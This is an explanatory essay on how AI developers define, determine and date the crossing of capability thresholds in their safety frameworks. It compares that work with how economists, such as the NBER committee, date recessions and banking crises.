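# Dating and defining AI capability thresholds with methods from recession and crisis dating

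## What are if-then commitments, and why does it matter when their conditions are met?

An if-then commitment is a promise to take specific safety measures if an AI system reaches a given capability or a given event occurs. AI companies began publishing such promises in 2023 to prepare for dangers that their models did not yet pose. A promise takes effect only when somebody decides that its condition has been met, and that decision has turned out to be hard. Economists face a similar difficulty in deciding when a recession began or whether a country has had a banking crisis. Over many decades, they have developed numerical rules, expert committees and routines for correcting earlier answers. Very little literature covers how much of their practice suits AI, so most of the comparison is inference from two separate fields.

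### One commitment in detail

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments with the evaluation nonprofit METR in 2023, explained it to general readers in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His worked example is about chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, but an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to the model.

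The "if" in his example is a capability, which he calls a tripwire. The model can advise a malicious person well enough that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant experience, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. The "then" is a pair of protections. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also store the model so that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and strip out its safety training. A developer that cannot provide these protections should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

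Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect such a model very soon and people who expect it never can accept the same commitment. The skeptics think it will require little more than some testing. But their agreement lasts only as long as both sides can later recognize the tripwire, and nobody can observe it directly. The decisive experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that experiment, evaluators use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, most often when Karnofsky wrote, questions about biology and chemistry. Such questions are easier than the real task, so they work only as rule-out tests. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

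Three company frameworks have shaped the practice. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. By early 2026, eleven companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research center GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had also drawn on the frameworks.

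Companies differ in how firmly they commit to a specific response when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold. A "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels and, below them, Tracked Capability Levels, but the company may wait until a model reaches a level to choose the specific protections. Anthropic has loosened its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from more demanding ones, which it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. Williams and Freund point out that the February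 2026 revision also dropped the pledge to pause when protections were not ready. Crossing a threshold still has consequences under this policy. For example, Anthropic promises risk reports with outside review at its threshold for automated research.

### What can stand after the "if"

The usual condition in an if-then commitment is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability beyond which a model could pose unacceptable risk unless its developer adds protections. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. A risk threshold is a ceiling on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, such as the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

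Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. People ultimately care about risk, which is very hard to estimate for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

Some conditions concern the speed of AI progress. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as Critical if a model is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if models produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. It calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. One version of Anthropic's threshold for automated research also concerns speed. The company considers it met if it observes *or expects* a doubling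 in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

A rate of progress is visible only across a series of models, so the evidence builds up slowly. Someone also has to judge the cause, since more computing power or more staff could speed up progress too. The words "or expects" let Anthropic decide that the condition is met before the evidence is complete. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic did so in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models.

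The condition can also be an event in the world. A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful AI event that reveals a larger danger and could prompt action, though definitions differ. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an event that recently prompted action. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI immediately stopped the runs on its research computers in which a model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The incident, along with early signs that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, then led OpenAI to pause one stage of training its latest models for two weeks. Events are visible, so people tend to argue less about whether one happened than about what it revealed. But an event is a poor substitute for a capability threshold, because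 a model can have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it to do harm.

### What counts, whether it happened, and when

People who disagree about a threshold are often answering different questions. Definition specifies which ability counts, at what level, and with how much help. Determination establishes whether the threshold has been crossed; formally, it is a statement by whoever has the authority to make one. Dating establishes when the crossing happened. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, discusses at length how to define thresholds and lists how to determine a crossing among the open questions.

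In an invented case, a company promises to tighten its security once a model can do a month of a junior programmer's work without help. In March it gives a new model ten month-long projects, and the model completes four. Ana and Ben, who are both honest and have no stake in the company, read the results. They agree that the model crosses the threshold if it finishes at least half of the projects without human help. Ana thinks it has crossed, because a broken testing tool caused two of the six failures and she is confident the model would otherwise have finished those projects. Ben says it has not, because it finished only four.

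In June a customer connects the same model to better tools, and it completes eight projects. Ana and Ben now agree that the model is over the threshold, but they disagree about when it crossed. Ben says June, when a model first did the work. Ana says March, because the model has not changed since then and could have done the work if the company had tested it properly. By her date, but not his, the company ran a model above the threshold for three months without the promised security. If they had never settled the definition, and Ben had taken "without help" to exclude a customer's special tools, they would still disagree after the June results about whether the model had crossed the threshold at all.

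Ana's worry is justified. Karnofsky warns in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Experts also disagree about this in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

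### False alarms, misses and delays

A false alarm is a declaration that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not. A miss is a failure to declare a crossing that happened. A delay is the time between a crossing and its late declaration, and while it lasts it does the same damage as a miss.

A false alarm first affects the developer, through extra engineering work, lost sales and slower research. The safeguards OpenAI introduced in August 2026, which it thought justified, give some idea of the scale. Monitoring alone took computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored model runs used, and OpenAI said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". False alarms also harm customers, including security teams that would have used a strong model to find and fix flaws. After repeated false alarms, people may ignore later warnings.

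If a developer misses a threshold crossing, the harm falls mainly on outsiders, who could be victims of an attack that the safeguards would have prevented. OpenAI's framework concerns events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The developer could be harmed too, and OpenAI counts its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a model with Critical hacking capability. The harm from a late declaration depends on how long the protections take to build. If they take six months and the declaration comes one month after the crossing, outsiders are exposed for seven months.

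Under a voluntary framework, the company that decides whether a threshold has been met bears most of the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a miss. This is a reason to expect misses even from people acting in good faith. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave a version of this argument for rewriting its policy. Anthropic's argument was that declaring one of the higher thresholds met would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

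Developers can change the balance between misses and false alarms by acting early. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with protections taking effect when tests show that the tripwire is near. Google similarly uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A wider buffer means fewer misses and shorter delays, but more false alarms.

### Acting now and recording later

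How long a determination can wait depends on its purpose. One that triggers safeguards has to be a real-time call, made with only the data available at the moment, because better security does little good after someone has stolen the model's weights. A historical record can use a retrospective date, assigned later from fuller and corrected data.

OpenAI made a real-time call about Astra on August 7, 2026. After a few days of internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model wherever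 it acted as an agent. On September 1, the company reported in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had persuaded it that the model did meet the threshold.

"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker standard of proof than "meets". It is a sensible standard for a trigger, since waiting for "meets" would have left Astra under the older controls for another 25 days. If the later evidence had suggested that Astra was below the threshold, the August measures would have been unnecessary, but the decision to adopt them would still have been defensible given what OpenAI knew at the time.

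When Astra first gained the ability during training is a separate question that can wait. A researcher with better tests and saved copies of the model might answer it a year later. The answer would come too late to protect anyone in August 2026, but it could show how long the ability went unnoticed and which tests detected it first. Both findings would help whoever sets the next threshold.

### Two hidden states in economics

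A recession is a marked fall in economic activity that spreads across an economy and lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of academic economists dates recessions, usually well after the event.

A banking crisis is a period in which much of a country's banking system is failing or stays open only because the government steps in. The familiar signs are bank runs and heavy losses. Economists who list past crises do not always agree on which episodes to include.

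Economists had to define recessions and banking crises because nobody can observe either directly. Statistical agencies measure employment, income, production and sales, and economists infer from these series together whether the economy as a whole is in recession. Each series contains errors and arrives late, the agencies later revise many of the figures, and one series may rise while another falls. Trouble in banks can be even harder to see, because a bank can hide bad loans in its accounts and a prompt rescue can prevent the run that would have made the crisis obvious. Without an agreed definition, two researchers studying the causes of banking crises may study different sets of events.

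The ability in Karnofsky's example is hidden in much the same way, and evaluators have to infer it from test scores, laboratory studies and expert opinion. Anthropic (2026) has described being stuck in a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons, where its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low but could not show that it was high.

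## Why have AI companies found it hard to say whether a threshold was crossed?

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in 2023, it hoped that an approaching threshold would push staff to finish stricter safeguards before a launch. It also hoped that evidence that a model had reached a dangerous level would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the thresholds had led it to build better safeguards but had done little to create agreement about the risks. Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. The best-documented case is chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic described its "zone of ambiguity".

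### From quick tests to slow ones

A rule-out test is informative only while models fail it. Once they pass, the test is saturated, and higher scores hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. Evaluators then need evidence about whether people accomplish more in practice with the model than without it. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

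The delay matters more when a trial finds no danger, because people then learn very little about the stronger model in use by the time the trial ends. A finding that the older model gave dangerous help is still useful, since its successor can probably give such help too.

Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by acting as if its models had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic could introduce these safeguards on its own, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

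The precaution did not help Anthropic persuade anyone else. A company can accept a burden because of a suspicion, but its rivals and governments may reasonably ask for evidence before they do the same. Anthropic conceded that its own doubts made a "weak external case" for joint action. The problem gets worse at higher capability levels, where no company can provide the necessary safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

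### Anthropic's calls in 2026

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. The known-weapons threshold covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. As worded in April 2026, the novel-weapons threshold covered a model that could significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

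That month the company applied both thresholds to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking skills. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company wrote that it was "hard to be confident" about whether a model passes the known-weapons threshold. Its test results pointed in different directions:

- On two long automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94, where Anthropic considered anything above 0.80 notable.
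- More than a dozen experts rated how much the model would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, exactly the score at which Anthropic sees a meaningful sign of known-weapons ability.
- Twelve biologists used the model to write a protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. They did better than a group with only the internet, but their protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

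Anthropic applied strong safeguards anyway. It also said that once it has protections in place for a threshold, it may do a less detailed analysis of whether the threshold was crossed, because the answer then matters less to the overall risk. This is sensible safety policy, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to date the crossing.

On novel weapons, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. None of the experts gave it a 4, a rating Anthropic would have wanted from at least a third of them. But the company admitted that under a "very literal reading" of its wording, this model and many others already gave significant help, since they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic had meant much greater help, comparable to having a world-leading expert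 always on call.

In May Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold to fit the danger it had in mind. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. In June Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross it, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than before.

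The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise about protecting crops from disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a partner skilled in using language models. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible plans than all the specialist pairs. The sample was tiny and the task was defensive, but the result is close to what we would expect to see if a model could substitute for scarce expertise. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and it restricted access to the model's advanced biology skills even though it had not declared that the threshold was crossed.

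In April 2026 Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether its model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. In June it treated the model as having crossed it, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed it but fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty". The known-weapons crossing could defensibly be dated to May 2025, when the safeguards began, to September 2026, or to several points in between.

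The latest model, version 5.2, came out in November. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organizations must apply to use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. In one exercise, graders had given no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But Mowshowitz asked what score would have counted as a crossing, and he doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect one in advance.

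### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies ran into the same difficulty. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. Google DeepMind's first critical level in this area concerns help to people with limited resources. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for that level, which is a warning, not a finding that the model has reached the level.

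### What better wording can fix

Thresholds are hard to judge partly because their wording is vague. "Significantly help" does not specify an amount, so one evaluator can apply it to any useful reference tool while another reserves it for a model that replaces an expert. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is more specific about novel weapons than the April version, so evaluators would have less to disagree about. It describes a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and a model that would replace world-leading specialists, who might number in the hundreds.

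A definition can also state the baseline against which a model's help is measured. Suppose that each new model lets a team finish a project in three-quarters of the time it needed with the previous model. Each model saves 25 percent compared with its predecessor, but the third saves about 58 percent compared with the tools that existed before the first, because 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 is roughly 0.42. An evaluator who always compares a model with the one before it might never declare a crossing, even as the total saving keeps growing.

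Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold now has a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The known-weapons threshold in the same policy still uses the words "significantly help" without a stated baseline. Test results also lack a fixed baseline. In June, graders estimated that the crop-disease plans, which took 16 hours with Mythos 5, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. In the November exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The tasks differed, and the tools that graders imagined people using instead may have differed too, so we can't tell from these estimates which model helped more.

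More exact wording may also change what counts as crossing a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objected that the new novel-weapons threshold covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers but still do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have sounded very much like a crossing. Anthropic says in its defense that the old wording never described the danger it was worried about. Both points can be true, and when a company changes its wording as its models approach a threshold, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is clarifying the threshold or retreating from it.

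A company could also partly answer Mowshowitz's question about what score would count by announcing, before testing, which combination of results it would treat as a crossing. Outsiders could then check the decision, even if they disagreed with the cutoffs. Anthropic has published cutoffs for many individual tests, but its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision after considering all the evidence. Mowshowitz calls the result "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions have been good.

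### What better wording cannot fix

Even when a threshold is clear, evaluators need tests that models can fail. Anthropic left several chemical and biological tests out of the April report because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had saturated them. It had the same problem with its threshold for automated AI research. Companies can replace saturated tests with harder ones, but these tend to be expert panels and trials with people, which take longer and depend more on judgment. Anthropic acknowledged that losing its most concrete tests left it with methods that involve "more fundamental uncertainty".

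A definition also can't speed up a slow study. It might help if companies started trials earlier in a model's development or paid for more of them to run at once. But people need time to learn and carry out laboratory work, and in 2026 Anthropic was releasing a stronger model every few months.

The most fundamental problem is that test scores are an unreliable measure of how much real harm a model could enable. To build a working weapon, an attacker with a good plan would also need practical laboratory skill, which people acquire mostly by doing the work, and would have to obtain materials without being caught. Anthropic says these factors are hard to quantify, so even a perfect score on a planning test would leave the real risk uncertain. A model with a mediocre score might still give a capable group the one piece of advice it was missing.

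A company could avoid the gap by defining the threshold as a test result, such as a median expert rating of 2. Anyone with the results could then tell whether the model had crossed it. But the company's promise would then be about the test instead of the danger, and developers would have a reason to aim for scores just under the line. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

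### What experts agree on

Many specialists saw these difficulties coming. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They ran the survey in September and October 2024, before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. About 70 percent of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and other institutions.

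The experts most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56), followed closely by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They also agreed that weaknesses in existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), though people from the private sector averaged only 0.67, against 1.46 for everyone else. Company employees may know more about how well the tests work, or they may have more reason to defend them. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework", and companies still make most of these judgments about themselves.

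Experts agreed less on what should happen after a model crosses a capability threshold. They supported extra protections (1.23), but whether to use capability thresholds to decide on pausing development was among the questions that divided them most (0.50).

The survey is a limited guide to 2026. Its questions were based on the assumption that thresholds are worth having, and some were ambiguous. For example, experts strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which could mean that they should survive changes in technology or that they should be updated often.

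The experts also gave only mild support to the idea that thresholds should be numerical, or at least expressed as ranges. Their ratings averaged 0.62, and about a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed. Their ratings of a strict rule against deploying any model that exceeds a risk threshold averaged exactly zero, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk.

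## How does a committee decide when a US recession began?

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit, dates US recessions. Like the experts in the AI survey, the committee's economists are wary of strict numerical limits, and they set no minimum fall in output or employment for a recession. They study several measures of the economy, decide whether a recession has happened, and name the month it began.

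The committee names two turning points for each recession. The peak is the month when economic activity is highest before a significant decline, and the trough is the month when it is lowest before a sustained rise. The recession runs from the month after the peak through the month of the trough, so it leaves out the time when the economy is growing again but still weak. For example, the committee dates the end of the Great Recession to June 2009, although payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*.

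### Depth, diffusion and duration

The committee applies three criteria from NBER's definition of a recession: depth, diffusion and duration. None of them has a fixed cutoff.

The committee judges depth, or how far activity falls, partly by comparison with earlier recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001* (2001) reported that employment had fallen by an average of 1.1 percent in the previous six recessions, and industrial production by 4.6 percent. By October 2001, employment was down about 0.7 percent and industrial production close to 6 percent. The committee was not sure that the decline was large enough to qualify as a recession until the October figures arrived.

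Diffusion is how widely the decline spreads. Manufacturing began to shrink in the fall of 2000, but for about five months the rest of the economy grew fast enough to keep total employment rising. The committee considered an earlier peak but chose March 2001, when total employment began to fall.

Duration is how long the decline lasts. "More than a few months" has no exact meaning, but before 2020 the shortest recession in NBER's records, which go back to 1854, lasted six months.

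The committee calls these criteria "somewhat interchangeable" in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. A downturn must meet each of them to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another. The clearest example is the pandemic recession, when activity peaked in February 2020 and collapsed in March. When the committee announced the peak on June 8, it did not yet know how long the decline would last, but it reasoned that the fall was already deep and widespread enough to count as a recession even if it proved brief. The trough came in April, so the recession lasted two months, a third as long as the previous shortest.

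A strict minimum of four months would have excluded the 2020 collapse in jobs and production, which the committee called unprecedented. But because the criteria are flexible, nobody can tell in advance how deep a short decline has to be to count as a recession. For example, the published criteria would not settle whether a two-month downturn half as deep as the one in 2020 was a recession.

The pandemic also distorted the evidence, as NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains. The committee's usual measure of employment, a large survey of employers, counts people on paid leave as employed, and millions of workers were at home on full or partial pay. The committee therefore also used a survey of households that leaves them out. Both surveys ask about the part of the month around the 12th, so they missed the layoffs in late March. To fill that gap, the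 committee looked at new claims for unemployment insurance, which it normally gives almost no weight because they are a less reliable guide to the job market.

### Six monthly series without fixed weights

The committee chooses the month of a peak or trough mainly from six series:

- personal income, adjusted for inflation and without transfers, which are government payments such as unemployment benefits
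- payroll employment outside farming, from the survey of employers
- employment according to the survey of households
- consumer spending, adjusted for inflation
- sales by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers, adjusted for inflation
- industrial production, the output of factories, mines and utilities

In recent decades the committee has put the most weight on the first two. It also names the quarter of each turning point, giving equal weight to gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income (GDI). GDP estimates the economy's output from what people and businesses spend, while GDI estimates it from what they earn. The two should be equal, but statisticians measure them from different data, so the results often differ.

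The series almost never turn in the same month. Employment peaked 11 months after the peak NBER chose for 1973, and sales peaked 10 months before the one it chose for 1980. The committee therefore decides whether there is a recession separately from when it began. It first considers whether the decline so far would qualify as a recession even if the economy began to recover immediately after the latest available data. If it would, the committee then chooses the month of the peak. Robert Hall, its chair at the time, told Time magazine that members exchange emails first and usually hold a conference call only when they are convinced that a turning point has occurred, so the call is about when it happened.

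The NBER's committee used employment to date the start of the Great Recession. Its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) reports that GDP fell slightly at the end of 2007, rose in the first half of 2008 and then fell again, while GDI peaked in the third quarter of 2007. Payroll employment peaked in December 2007 and had fallen every month since, so the committee chose December. Jeffrey Frankel, a member of the committee, wrote in *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession* that output was on a rough plateau from the fall of 2007 to the summer of 2008, while the employment figures were clearer.

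When it dated the end of the same recession, the committee gave more weight to output. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* (2010) lists the low points of ten monthly indicators. Five reached their low in June 2009, one in July, income and hours worked in October, and both measures of employment in December. The committee chose June because, it argued, GDP and GDI had grown too strongly in the fourth quarter of 2009 for the trough to fall there, and employment often recovers late. Payroll employment, for example, had kept falling for 21 months after the 2001 recession ended.

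Averaging the months in which the ten indicators reached their lows would have put the trough in August 2009, when none of them was at its low. Fixed weights could avoid that result, but they would also have to suit episodes as different as 2009 and 2020. The committee prefers to decide each time how informative each series is. It does follow some conventions. For example, when activity levels off before changing direction, the committee places the turning point at the end of the flat stretch.

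### Why two falling quarters are not enough

News reports often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Most recessions the committee identifies fit this rule, but the committee gives four reasons for not adopting it. GDP is only one of the measures the committee considers. The rule ignores the depth of a decline, so two tiny declines would count. GDP figures are quarterly, while the committee's main task is to name a month. In quarterly data, the committee gives GDI as much weight as GDP.

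The two-quarter rule can also give different results as GDP figures are revised, as it did for the 2001 recession. When the committee announced the March peak in November 2001, official figures showed GDP growing slightly in the second quarter and declining in the third. Fourth-quarter figures were not yet available, so the rule could not have identified a recession. By the time of NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement October 21, 2003* (2003), revised figures showed GDP contracting in each of the first three quarters of 2001, which would have satisfied the rule. After further revisions, NBER now reports that the recession did not include two consecutive quarters of decline. The committee kept its March 2001 date throughout.

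The rule also takes longer than two quarters to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) points out that if GDP began to fall in January, people using the rule would have to wait until August for the second quarter's figures. Even then, a later revision could turn one of the declines into growth.

### What the committee gains by waiting

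The committee has no deadline for announcing a turning point. Since its creation in 1978, it has taken between 4 and 21 months, averaging about 7 months for peaks and 15 for troughs.

| Peak | Announced | Delay in months | Trough | Announced | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
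| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

Two of these recessions, in 1990 and 2020, had already ended when the committee announced that they had begun. In July 1981 the committee announced that one recession had ended, and it later chose that same month as the peak before the next.

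The committee waits to name a peak until it is confident that the decline already qualifies as a recession, and to name a trough until it is confident that any new decline would be a separate recession rather than a continuation of the old one. Waiting also gives statisticians time to correct their first estimates. In April 2010, most indicators had turned up, but the committee decided that naming a trough for the Great Recession would be "premature", according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010* (2010). It does not use forecasts, so it could not rely on the widespread expectation that growth would continue. Brookings' *Who Decides When The Recession Ends?* reports that committee members Frankel and Robert Gordon thought the recession had probably ended in the second half of 2009, but a sizeable majority was not yet confident. In September, after two more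 rounds of revisions to GDP and GDI, the committee named June 2009 as the trough.

The committee has never changed a date it has announced, but this is weak evidence that the dates are correct, because it seldom reconsiders them. Romer and Romer, two economists who were committee members, wrote in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019) that NBER had not seriously considered revising its dates in more than 40 years. The committee did recheck the December 2007 peak at its April 2010 meeting, and kept it.

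The most common complaint about the committee is that it is slow. Hall said that for about six months, the financial press usually "excoriates us for tardy action". The committee answers that its dates are meant for research. In The Harvard Crimson's *US Economy's Slide Officially a Recession* (2001), Martin Feldstein, then NBER's president, said, "Our purpose is not to surprise the world", and explained that the dates help people compare business cycles. The Congressional Research Service agreed that economists can wait for the dates. Policymakers who want to soften a recession can't wait, because it may be over before the committee announces it.

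This is a good defense as long as no urgent decision, such as when to add safeguards to an AI model, depends on such a slow committee.

The announcements still matter in politics. President George W. Bush said the November 2001 announcement made it more urgent for Congress to pass an economic stimulus package, CNN Money (2001) reported. Bill Clinton had made the weak economy a major theme of his 1992 campaign against Bush's father. In December 1992, the month after the election, the committee announced that the recession had ended in March 1991.

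### How a private committee gained authority

NBER was founded in 1920, decades before governments published the quarterly GDP figures that economists use now. One of its founders, Wesley Mitchell, wanted to measure how prices, production and other parts of the economy behaved over the business cycle, so he needed to know when each cycle began and ended. NBER published its first dates in 1929. Mitchell and his colleague Arthur Burns later admitted that most of the original dates had been "fixed in something of a hurry".

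Researchers used the dates anyway, and in 1961 the US Commerce Department began printing them in a monthly publication without endorsing them. The government has never produced a rival list. According to Time, Geoffrey Moore, a veteran NBER researcher, chose the dates more or less alone for years. Feldstein thought a committee would do the job better and set one up soon after becoming NBER president.

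NBER's president appoints the members, who are experts on the economy as a whole, after consulting the committee's chair and the chair of NBER's board. The board's executive committee must approve the appointment of the dating committee's chair. Eight members took part in the 2020 decision. Hall led the committee for 46 years, from its creation until 2024, when Valerie Ramey, a member since 2017, succeeded him. He later left the committee. His long tenure probably helped keep decisions consistent while the rules were unwritten, but it also means that the committee has hardly any experience of working under anyone else.

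Romer and Romer argue that having a single accepted judge prevents confusion and stops people from choosing whichever dates suit their own agendas. They knew of no competing set of modern US dates that attracted much attention. The committee's members have much less at stake than AI companies that judge their own thresholds, since NBER does not have to pay for anything when a recession begins. At least one member had political experience, however, since Feldstein had chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers.

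### Doubtful episodes in the euro area

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, and the Euro Area Business Cycle Network (EABCN) run a similar committee for the euro area. It dates recessions by quarter rather than by month because the quarterly figures for Europe are more reliable. Like the US committee, it looks for a significant decline across the economy. Until 2012 it also required a turning point to appear in most member countries, but CEPR-EABCN explains that it dropped this condition to judge the euro area as a whole.

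The European committee is more open about episodes it finds hard to classify. It publishes a statement every spring and fall, even when it has no turning point to announce. By June 2023, GDP had fallen very slightly for two quarters, and many people were talking about a recession. The committee responded with a statement headed "Not every downturn is a recession" (CEPR-EABCN's *Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee* (2023)). Employment was still growing and unemployment was at a record low of 6.5 percent, so the committee thought it would be premature to declare a recession. It added that if a broad slowdown followed, the earlier peak might or might not be the third quarter of 2022. In March 2024, after two more quarters in which growth was "a whisper below zero", it again did not declare a recession.

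At the start of the pandemic, the committee put off deciding whether the euro area was in a recession or had suffered a brief interruption in an expansion. It later dated a recession from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020. GDP fell for two quarters the following winter, but the committee treated this as part of an "unsteady expansion".

When it announced that activity had peaked in the third quarter of 2011, it also estimated a 75 percent probability that it would still choose that quarter with the data available three years later, according to Bruegel's *Blogs review*. These statements create a public record of downturns that nearly met the definition of a recession. NBER's list includes only recessions, so readers can't use it to identify the downturns that nearly qualified.

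### Opacity and proposals for reform

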